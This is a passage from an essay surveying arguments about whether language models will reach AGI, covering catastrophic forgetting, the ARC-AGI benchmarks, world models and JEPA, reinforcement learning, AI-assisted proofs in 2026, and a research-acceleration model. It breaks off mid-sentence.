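Suppose a developer takes a finished model and trains it on a new task. Each step moves the parameters by −η × g_new, where η is the step size and g_new is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on the new task rises fastest. For a small step, the loss on an old task changes by approximately

ΔL_old ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

The product in brackets is positive if the same adjustment helps both tasks, and negative if improving on the new task makes the model worse at the old one. The negative case also occurs during pretraining, but there the examples are mixed, so later steps repair the damage. When the model trains on the new examples alone, no later steps do this. Since each parameter contributes to many skills, the damage may also appear in skills nobody thought to test.

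Training a neural network on a new task can erase what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to a number, then learned to add two and lost most of what it had learned first. The simplest remedy is to keep mixing in old examples, which requires storing them and training on them again. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) instead estimated how much each parameter mattered to the old tasks and penalized changes to the important ones. Protecting more parameters leaves less capacity for learning new tasks.

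Several results from 2025 were encouraging. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning (RL) causes less forgetting than training on example answers, for the same improvement on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far training shifted the model's outputs on that task, and RL tends to find solutions close to what the model already does. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on older questions. Its score fell by 89% when they updated all the parameters, but by 11% when they updated only the few memory slots most specific to the new facts. The model learned the new facts equally well either way.

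In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study notes on a passage and train on them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without access to the text, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as the model studied more passages, it got worse at the earlier ones. All three experiments show that forgetting can be reduced, but they used small models and a limited series of lessons, so whether a model could learn on the job for years remains open.

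### What developers use instead

Companies mostly avoid the problem by leaving the parameters unchanged and giving the model more to read. GPT-6 Astra scored between 96% and 100% on tests of finding information in inputs of up to a million tokens, according to Willison (2026). At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a million tokens is about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. Each time the model reads that whole record, it costs $10 at Astra's list price, before any discount for repeated text.

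Longer histories have to go into notes or files that the model can search. These work well for facts and instructions, such as a client's preferred format, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. Patel has compared this way of learning to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written advice to the next, who has never played. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz expects this to slow progress less than Patel does.

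Developers can also collect what deployed models have learned and train the next version on it, together with the old data. Every copy of the new version then benefits, whereas each human apprentice has to learn separately. But this retraining happens months later, and it will probably leave out anything private or specific to one workplace.

Notes can make a very large difference within a task. The best evidence for this comes from the ARC-AGI tests, which are also relevant to whether models can learn quickly at all.

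### The ARC-AGI tests

In the first two versions of Chollet's test, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles in the second version combine several rules or require more steps.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version of the benchmark, a set of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment with a few keys or clicks, find out what counts as winning, and then get through increasingly difficult levels.

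| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human results | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | At least two testers solved every task | At least two of ten testers completed every game |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | A few minutes for most games |
| Early language models | GPT-3: 0% | GPT-4.5: 0%; o3: 1% to 2% | Best of four: 0.5% |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

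The latest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the human results for the first two versions of ARC-AGI come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* gives the early scores on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the tasks means that at least two people solved each task, not that a typical person solves them all.

ARC-AGI-1 is the clearest evidence that bigger pretraining runs were not enough. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), noted that scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then the reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 compute limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize later estimated that the larger run cost about $4,500 a task. A year after o3's results, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 a task.

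Some of the later gains may reflect training on similar puzzles. Developers can have a model generate new puzzles, check its solutions automatically, and train on millions of them. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened with both grid tests, intentionally or not. During one evaluation, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC-AGI's numbering of colors, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the numbering. The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, which used a small model built for the purpose, was also trained on artificial puzzles and scored 24% at 20 cents a task.

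Skill at the grids also carried over poorly to the games. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.5% and 92.5% on the first two versions, but only 7.8% on the third, which uses the games. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.55% on the same three versions.

### What GPT-6 Astra did in the games

A model's score on a level of ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many moves it needs. If h is a typical successful person's number of moves and a is the model's, the level score is

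S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many moves as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The average gives later levels more weight, and a cap keeps a few very efficient levels from making up for levels the model didn't finish. Only moves count, so reasoning longer between them doesn't lower the score.

In September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With this harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol used the standard harness.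 A fair comparison uses Astra's score with the standard harness, 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase in two months.

Keeping the hidden reasoning mattered more than increasing the reasoning effort. Astra still scored 96.7% with the second harness when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Much of Astra's apparent inability to learn was therefore a failure to retain what it had already worked out. None of this changed Astra's parameters, and 虎嗅网 notes that Astra doesn't keep the notation it invents for one task when it starts another.

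Astra cost far more per game than a person. Averaged over the test set's 55 games, the 99.9% run cost about $342 a game and the 62.7% run about $475. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one completed.

Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The baseline is the median among players who completed the level, so it excludes anyone who got stuck. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to win, and it acknowledges that it was wrong about the leading models.

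### What the results mean for Chollet's position

Chollet was right that enlarging GPT-3 would not produce a system that handles unfamiliar puzzles; researchers had to add reasoning at test time. But the reasoning models still learned from vast amounts of text, and their scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from less than 1% to about 100% in roughly six months. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra's release, Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as expected and moved his AGI forecast earlier.

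Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that very inefficient training can produce an efficient learner. Its pretraining may do for it what evolution and childhood do for a person. The main reason to doubt that Astra learns efficiently is that OpenAI could have trained it on many similar games. The foundation made its private games unlike the public ones to reduce this advantage, but it can't inspect everything a company trains on. The results also don't show that Astra is highly intelligent by Chollet's formula, which divides skill by built-in knowledge and experience. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a model gains inside the game, not the trillions of tokens it was trained on beforehand.

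It is also unclear how far the ability extends. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and stresses that its games have fixed rules and definite goals. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh as saying the test measures "a very specific part of AGI". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but expects plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. Nearly three months after Astra's release, Patel still cited how quickly people master new video games as a key difference between them and AI. That's no longer true for small turn-based games when speed is counted in moves, but a commercial game that takes 40 hours and quick reflexes is a much harder test.

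### Training once and copying the result

Perhaps an AGI doesn't need to learn like a person. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent developer couldn't finish within a career. But a company can train a model on them once and then run millions of copies, as Patel himself points out in the essay on data.

The cost of teaching a model a skill is spread over every use of that skill. If teaching it costs F, each use costs c, and people use it N times, the cost per use is F/N + c. If a skill takes a million practice examples at $10 each, teaching it costs $10 million. That adds $1 to the cost of each use if people use the skill ten million times, but $10 million if a single firm needs it once.

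Most of a bookkeeper's work at a building company is matching invoices to orders, recording payments and preparing tax returns. Millions of firms need the same work done, so a developer can justify training a model to do it even if the training is very inefficient. When the tax rules change, the next version of the model can learn the new ones, and until then a copy of the current model can read them before it starts work.

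The rest of the job is specific to the company. For example, one supplier tends to bill twice, and the owner wants to hear about late payments by phone. A new bookkeeper learns this from a few corrections. A model can use the same corrections if someone writes them down and the model reads them at the right moment. It doesn't need to keep updating its parameters to handle facts like these, so critics are wrong to treat every workplace detail as an obstacle.

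The reply is weakest where experience has to change how someone judges a situation. After two years, a good bookkeeper notices that an invoice looks odd for this site manager at this stage of a project, and may not be able to explain why. No training set contains those two years of experience, and a million copies of the model at other firms don't help much. The firm's own records are far too few for a learner that needs thousands of attempts at each task. The copy at this firm has only general knowledge, notes and whatever it can infer during the session.

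There is little direct evidence of how often that's good enough. 虎嗅网 reports that an AI running a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved leave too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Many new shops lose money under human managers too, and nobody ran a second shop for comparison. It would be more informative to know whether the AI made fewer of these mistakes in the fourth month than in the first, since even a well-read person who was still approving every leave request by then would be a poor manager.

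Patel thinks some jobs require much more unfamiliar thinking than others, and that software engineering requires it daily. In June 2026, Patel was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would rise by 2028. If Patel is right, broad training and copying could automate a large share of common tasks while leaving many whole jobs to people.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues instead that developers wouldn't have to collect millions of examples of every job, because AI researchers in a data center could first invent a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. Gathering the data for each job might then take only a few months. The paper accepts that today's learning methods are inadequate and relies on faster research to replace them.

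## Whether world models, symbolic reasoning or experience of acting are needed

Critics say language models lack other things besides lasting, efficient learning. Yann LeCun thinks AGI needs a model of how the world changes, Gary Marcus thinks it needs explicit symbols and causes, and Rich Sutton thinks it needs to learn from the results of its actions. Other researchers think no single model will be AGI and that people will have to build it as a system of agents and tools. If any of them has identified something necessary that more training of the current kind can't supply, premise 4 is false. Each view also implied that language models would fail at certain things, and mathematical work in 2026 tested several of these predictions.

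### Predicting abstract states of the world

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now leads AMI Labs, which is betting $1.03 billion on an alternative to language models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He objects to generative models, which predict the data itself. This works for text, where the next token comes from a fixed list, but no such list exists for the next video frame. In a 2026 talk described in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he argued that most of what happens in the physical world is unpredictable at the level of pixels, so video generators invent plausible details.

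LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the next observation. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. In the version set out in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), training works like this:

1. An encoder, E, turns the current observation o_k into a list of numbers called an embedding.
2. A predictor, P, takes that embedding and an action a_k, such as moving the arm left, and calculates the embedding it expects next. (A small function, g, puts the action into a suitable format.)
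3. The encoder turns the observation that actually followed, o_(k+1), into an embedding too.
4. The training program adjusts all three parts to bring the two embeddings closer together.

The loss is

L = ‖P(E(o_k), g(a_k)) − E(o_(k+1))‖² + λR(E)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. An encoder could minimize this term alone by giving every image the same embedding, which would make every prediction perfect but the embeddings useless. The second term, weighted by λ, discourages this by spreading the embeddings out.

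The encoder doesn't have to represent every leaf moving outside the window. To plan, the robot encodes a picture of the goal, runs many possible sequences of actions through the predictor, and picks the one that is predicted to end closest to the goal.

The encoder could also discard something important. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that one form of JEPA recovers the variables that govern its environment, for a broad class of environments. The proof assumes that the same statistical pattern of change holds throughout and that random disturbances are added to it. Those conditions may not hold in a kitchen where a cup can break permanently.

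A language model is a kind of world model too, but a very restricted one. Its state is the text so far, its only action is to add a token, and the effect of that action on the text is always known in advance. These restrictions are a serious limitation for a robot, but matter much less in mathematics, where it is the written argument that has to be right.

### Whether token errors compound

LeCun has also argued, in talks since 2023, that generating text one token at a time must go wrong in long answers. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, independently of the other tokens, and that there is no way back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

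P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer about 0.005% of the time. Cutting the error rate tenfold only allows answers ten times as long with the same chance of being correct.

The assumption that fails is that there is no way back. A reasoning model can notice a mistake a few lines later and correct it. If r is the probability, at each token, that an answer that has gone wrong gets back on track, then

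P(on track after n tokens) = r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) × (1 − r − e)^n

With r = 0, this is LeCun's formula. If r is greater than zero, only the last term shrinks toward zero as the answer gets longer. With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, the model is on track about 91% of the time, however long it writes.

Checking each step helps even more. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checks, about one proof in 38,000 is correct. If a checker immediately rejects each wrong step so the model can retry it, the model needs about 111 step attempts to finish the proof.

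The figures that 虎嗅网 reported for GPT-6 Astra don't fit a constant error rate either. Astra succeeds 80% of the time on 70-minute tasks. At a constant error rate, it would succeed about 10% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but the reported rate is 50%. Error correction may partly explain this, though tasks also differ in more than length, and some short ones are hard for the model.

LeCun's argument still applies where a system can't notice its mistakes or can't undo them. A system can fix a bad line in a draft proof, but a robot can't undo dropping a glass. JEPA's errors can also build up, since it makes long plans by feeding its own predictions back into the predictor. The usual remedy is again correction, in which the robot takes one action, looks at the result and plans again.

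### What JEPA models can do so far

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then handle objects in settings it hadn't trained in. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that it took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes using a model that generates pixels.

Sixteen seconds is still slow for a robot, and much of the work in 2026 went into faster planning. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) leaves the world model unchanged and trains other networks to propose good plans, so the robot needn't refine each plan by trial and error. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports planning 32.3 times as fast as earlier JEPAs. Success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. This is rapid progress, but the model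 still failed more than half of the long tasks.

In October 2026, LeCun and Balestriero released a study in which a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, as Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM...*. If that advantage carries over to useful work, it is evidence that very large models aren't necessary for physical understanding. The study doesn't show that a larger JEPA would become generally intelligent.

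LeCun's predictions about language models have a mixed record. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, even if it were "GPT-5000". Language models were answering such questions correctly by 2023. In the 2026 talk, he granted that they can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor data. This claim is much narrower than saying they can't reason about the world.

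The two approaches may also be compatible. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) applied JEPA-style training to language models. If such hybrids work best, LeCun would be right about the value of JEPA-style training but wrong that language models are a dead end.

### Symbols, causes and proof checkers

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are bad at applying a rule to cases unlike their training examples. In one experiment, Marcus trained a small network to copy even numbers written in binary. It failed on odd numbers because the last digit had always been 0 in training. A program with an explicit symbol for "whatever the input is" can copy both even and odd numbers. Marcus's *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) proposes combining networks with such symbols, stored knowledge, and models of the situation a system is reasoning about.

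In a related argument, the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposes that AI needs explicit models of cause and effect. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. In Pearl's notation, P(storm | needle low) is high, while P(storm | do(needle low)) is no higher than usual. Records of needle readings and weather alone aren't enough to distinguish these probabilities, because the records would look the same if barometers caused storms.

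This is a good argument against learning causes from passive records, but language models learn from more than these. They read descriptions of experiments, and an agent that changes a line of code and reruns the program is doing an experiment. So in principle, models can learn about causes. Tests of the kind Sarma and colleagues recommend could measure how well they do so.

Many current systems already combine neural networks with symbolic programs. The best example is the use of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step against fixed logical rules. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus stresses that the proof depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. On this reading, a hybrid system produced a famous AI success.

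Marcus is right that the whole system was a hybrid, but two results from 2026 count against the stronger claim that a network can't reason reliably without symbolic help. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture without any program built to search for proofs, and mathematicians checked the result. OpenAI's agents also found their Navier–Stokes proof before GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours formalizing it in Lean. The agents could run code while they worked, so they had symbolic tools, but OpenAI mentions no symbolic component inside the model.

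Marcus's practical point is stronger. No program can reliably reject a bad diagnosis or business plan the way Lean can reject a bad proof. Success in mathematics may therefore depend on unusually good error checking, which other kinds of work don't have.

### Learning from the consequences of action

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, argue that human data can't take AI much beyond what people already know. They want agents that act on their surroundings, learn from a continuous stream of their own experience, and get rewards based on the results of their actions, such as a lower heart rate or a working program, rather than on a person's opinion of the plan. Their example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated about 100 million more through trial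 and error in a proof system.

The training method for this is reinforcement learning (RL). In a simple version, each attempt changes the parameters in proportion to

(reward − average reward) × ∇ log p(attempt)

where p is the probability the model gave to that attempt, and ∇ log p is the direction that would raise it fastest. Attempts that do better than average become more likely, even if no person would have made them.

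Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with Patel and called language models a dead end. Sutton argued that they learn what a person would say but get no feedback on whether it is true. On this view, systems that learn from experience alone will outperform systems that start from human text.

RL has since produced much of the progress in language models, which supports Silver and Sutton's main argument. But developers got that progress by adding RL to pretrained models, and the formula suggests why. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has about a 6% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, while one that solves it once in a billion has almost no chance. Training on human text raises a model's success rate from the second level to the first. The evidence so far is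 therefore against Sutton's stronger claim.

Current models also get much poorer experience than Silver and Sutton had in mind. It consists of separate tasks that developers have prepared, and it normally ends when the company releases the model. Researchers disagree about whether skills learned this way carry over to real work. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel asked three researchers what could still prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a scenario in which models master every task that anyone turns into a training environment but still do poorly on other tasks. He thought this unlikely, since RL already generalizes to some extent. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that this was a possible obstacle, and added that models still hold research back where their judgment is weak or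 they can't check their own work.

### AGI as a system of agents and tools

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, argue that one model has to compromise between tasks that would each be best served by different parameters. They would give each kind of task to a specialist agent and use a router to choose between them. Their mathematical argument compares how fast errors shrink as the number of training examples, N, grows:

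error of a single model ≈ N^(−1/D)

error of a routed system ≈ K × N^(−1/d)

D is the number of dimensions needed to describe all the tasks together, d is the number needed for the most complex single task, and K is the number of specialists. To halve its error, the single model needs 2^D times as many examples, while the system of specialists needs 2^d times as many. If D is 20 and d is 5, the single model needs about a million times as many examples and the system needs 32 times as many.

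Liao and colleagues assume most of what their comparison is meant to prove. They treat the router as nearly perfect, but recognizing what kind of problem an unfamiliar task poses may be the hardest part of being general. They also assume that a single model can't exploit the structure in its data, whereas the Chinchilla formula implies that real language models need only about ten times as much text to halve their reducible loss. Nor does a single model have to compromise between tasks if some setting of its parameters is good for all of them, which is more likely in a large network.

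OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The agents all used the same general model but had different instructions and had already tried different things. Together they produced about 130 billion tokens. If a single wrong token had ruined the whole effort, a 50% chance of success would have required an error rate of about one in 190 billion. The system worked because agents could explore separately and discard what failed.

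Running thousands of agents is also a way to use more compute, so defenders of scale needn't object to it. The Navier–Stokes result doesn't show that 10,000 copies can make up for an ability every copy lacks.

### What AI proved in 2026

Three results tested these accounts especially well, because experts had worked on each problem for decades and the answers can't have been in the training data.

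The first concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. The best known arrangements, based on square grids, gave about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, and the extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows. OpenAI (2026) reported that the model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The proof uses tools from algebraic number theory that specialists knew well but hadn't expected to matter for this problem.

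The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. This resolves the Millennium Prize problem about these equations, whose official wording allows such a force. The proof doesn't show that the same can happen without a force.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, and it tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude.

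| | Unit distance, May | Navier–Stokes, September | Riemann hypothesis, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | A general-purpose OpenAI model | About 10,000 agents running a later OpenAI model | Anthropic's Claude |
| What people did | Gave the model a set of Erdős's problems | Chose the problem, moved agents onto it and passed findings between groups | Alpöge chose the approach and worked on the proof with Claude |
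| Who or what checked the proof | Outside mathematicians | Lean | Lean and several independent programs |

People contributed least to the unit distance result. On Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and gave that solution to the other agents. The final proof came 88 hours after the start. Quanta Magazine reports that the agents also relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, which was very different from what most mathematicians were trying.

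According to Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and found the right setting for the real problem. Alpöge writes that Claude then took the lead and made dozens of suggestions as surprising as the one quoted in the announcement. Marcus concludes that current AI could not have found the proof alone.

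An earlier attempt supports Marcus on this. In August, Anthropic staff set Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis with little more than encouragement. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 subordinate agents to vet its approaches. It found a new result about the zeros, which Anthropic calls an unintended byproduct, but the number theorist James Maynard saw no way for such methods to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. The November proof took a different route, which Alpöge had chosen.

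Marcus also says that an AGI wouldn't have needed a human guide, but that doesn't follow from any of the main definitions. Almost nobody could prove the Riemann hypothesis, with or without help, so needing Alpöge's help is no evidence that Claude falls short of a median person or even a well-educated one.

The proof is not in serious doubt. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day, after confirming that the theorem Alpöge's files prove is exactly the Riemann hypothesis and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Mathematicians are taking longer to understand it. Marcus called the 17 million lines of Lean inelegant, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true", as McBurnett (2026) recounts in *After the heroes*. The length matters less than it seemed to, because a 76,000-line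 version appeared five days later. But a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), still relied on the Lean version for thirteen steps it did not prove.

### Whether mathematics is more than proof

The philosopher Toby Ord had already argued, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), that results like these would leave the most important work undone. He points out that the number of possible mathematical statements grows exponentially with their length, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the unit distance problem by going through them all. Somebody has to find the few questions worth asking without first generating all the others.

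Ord also measures the value of a question in bits. If a theorem takes 1,000 bits to state, the yes-or-no question it answers already contains 999 of them. So a good question carries a lot of information, but counting bits is a poor measure of the work involved. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and finding the one missing bit, whether it was true, took another 167 years.

Ord's best examples are new fields, such as curved or higher-dimensional geometry. A mathematician could have explained their key ideas to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for two thousand years. Ord saw very little evidence that AI could come up with such ideas, and little that it couldn't, because nobody has a good test for this skill. Without a test, developers also lack an obvious reward for training it.

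In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel accepts nearly all of this but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem even without the ability to ask deep questions. Patel adds that solving well-defined problems matters more in AI research than in mathematics, because companies care whether a training method works, not whether it leads to a new theory. This argument concerns what AI can achieve without the skills Ord describes, so it does not challenge Ord's view of mathematics.

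The later results count somewhat against Ord. Nobody gave Claude the intermediate statements of the Riemann proof, each of which was a question that the proof needed. Claude also suggested the length of a chain of constructions at the center of the argument, which Alpöge says would astonish other mathematicians. Models can therefore find good questions on the way to a fixed goal, where a proof eventually shows whether the question was useful. In all three cases, though, people had set the goal long ago.

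### Physical skill and other remaining limits

The mathematical results refute several general claims about language models, including that their errors must ruin any long argument and that they can only repeat ideas in their training data. The results don't test physical skill, though. LeCun says that machines can't yet do "even what a cat can do", and still points to the lack of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

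Repeated trials and automatic checking made mathematics easier, but a household robot can't try a million ways of carrying a full glass, and no program checks each movement in advance. The robot can practice in simulation, but a simulator is itself a world model, and the robot will learn the simulator's errors. LeCun's diagnosis therefore fits physical work much better than reasoning. World models often fail too, for example when the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a method, developed with LeCun, for adjusting to such surprises while planning.

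Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skill out of their definition of AGI. People who use such a definition can accept everything LeCun says about robots and still expect language models to reach AGI. For them, the more serious gap is in work that is entirely cognitive but hard to check, such as choosing a research question or running a business for a year. If models trained mostly on checkable tasks also become good at such work, Marcus's explanation of the mathematical results will be wrong.

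## The argument that faster research leads to AGI

Someone who thinks language models lack lasting memory, a world model or good judgment can still expect AGI soon if research is about to get much faster. The argument has three premises:

1. AI will become able to do most or all of the research that improves AI.
2. Research will then go much faster, even though ideas get harder to find and experiments need compute.
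3. The faster research will find whatever current systems lack.

This argument is about AI speeding up its own development. "Speed" can also mean companies racing each other, or running a system faster or in more copies, but these give less support to the claim that speed leads to AGI.

### Racing

A company that races hires more researchers, buys more chips and cuts delays. This brings AGI sooner if the company's approach would eventually have produced it, but otherwise the company only learns sooner that the approach can't lead to AGI.

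Adding researchers also speeds up progress less than proportionally, because they partly duplicate each other's work. If the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast. A method that would have taken ten years to find would then take about 6.6 years.

### Running a system faster or in more copies

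In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways to exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter.

More chips can provide the first two without any new ideas. If the roughly 10,000 agents in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem all worked for the full 88 hours, a single agent at the same pace would have needed about a century. No one would have waited that long, so the copies made a practical difference even if they added no new ability. To find out whether they added any, OpenAI would have to give a single agent the same 130 billion tokens.

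Genewein and colleagues agree that running more copies doesn't make an individual model more intelligent, but think that a large organization of copies might be much more capable than any of its members. Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from specialization. Today's groups of AI agents benefit mostly from working in parallel. Their specialization is often superficial, since the agents may be the same model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical models can gain from cooperating.

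The futurist Ramez Naam is more skeptical in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). He concludes from existing experiments that extra agents help a lot with solving many problems quickly but much less with solving harder ones, where gains often shrink fast and may stop altogether. Naam admits that experimental data is limited and that extending curves from small groups to a billion agents is a big leap.

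Both results are unsurprising, because extra copies help only if each has some chance of success, as with repeated attempts in reinforcement learning. Copies of the same model also tend to fail in the same way, which makes the extra ones less useful.

Bostrom argued that any of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, but he started with minds that already have all the human abilities. Genewein and colleagues likewise start with AGI and ask how it could become superintelligence. Neither argument shows that copies of a system that falls short of AGI can make up for what it lacks. For example, if a model forgets what it learned, a million copies of it will forget too, unless they can invent a better memory.

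### How AI could speed up its own development

Economists have a standard model of research that shows when such a process would feed on itself:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−b) × L^k

- A is software efficiency, meaning how much useful work developers get from a given amount of compute.
- dA/dt is how fast A is rising.
- L is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- k is less than 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.
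- b measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as A rises.
- c is a constant.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(−b) × L^k. If L stays the same and b is above zero, growth slows as the easy ideas run out.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. With the constants combined into a new one, C, the growth rate becomes

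growth rate = C × A^(k−b)

Each doubling of A takes 2^(b−k) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if k is greater than b and slows down if k is smaller. In the table, k is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

| | b = 0.4 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 1 year | 3.5 years |
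| Time for ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| The same, starting with 150 times as much research effort | 3.4 months | 6 months | 1 year |

In the first column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that A would become infinite after 7.7 years. That can't happen, so something outside the model, such as a physical limit on efficiency, has to stop the process.

The last row matters most for AGI. When AI first becomes able to do the research, a company may suddenly have far more researchers. With 150 times the effort, progress is 150^0.6, or about 20, times as fast. Even if b is 0.8 and progress then keeps slowing down, a thousandfold gain takes only a year. So if AGI needs only a limited amount of further progress, a large one-time speedup could be enough to reach it without an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating.

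### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by reassigning chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Training that many human researchers takes years.

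The 18-fold increase also doesn't mean that b is greater than k. If A grows at a steady rate, A^(−b) × L^k has to stay constant, so

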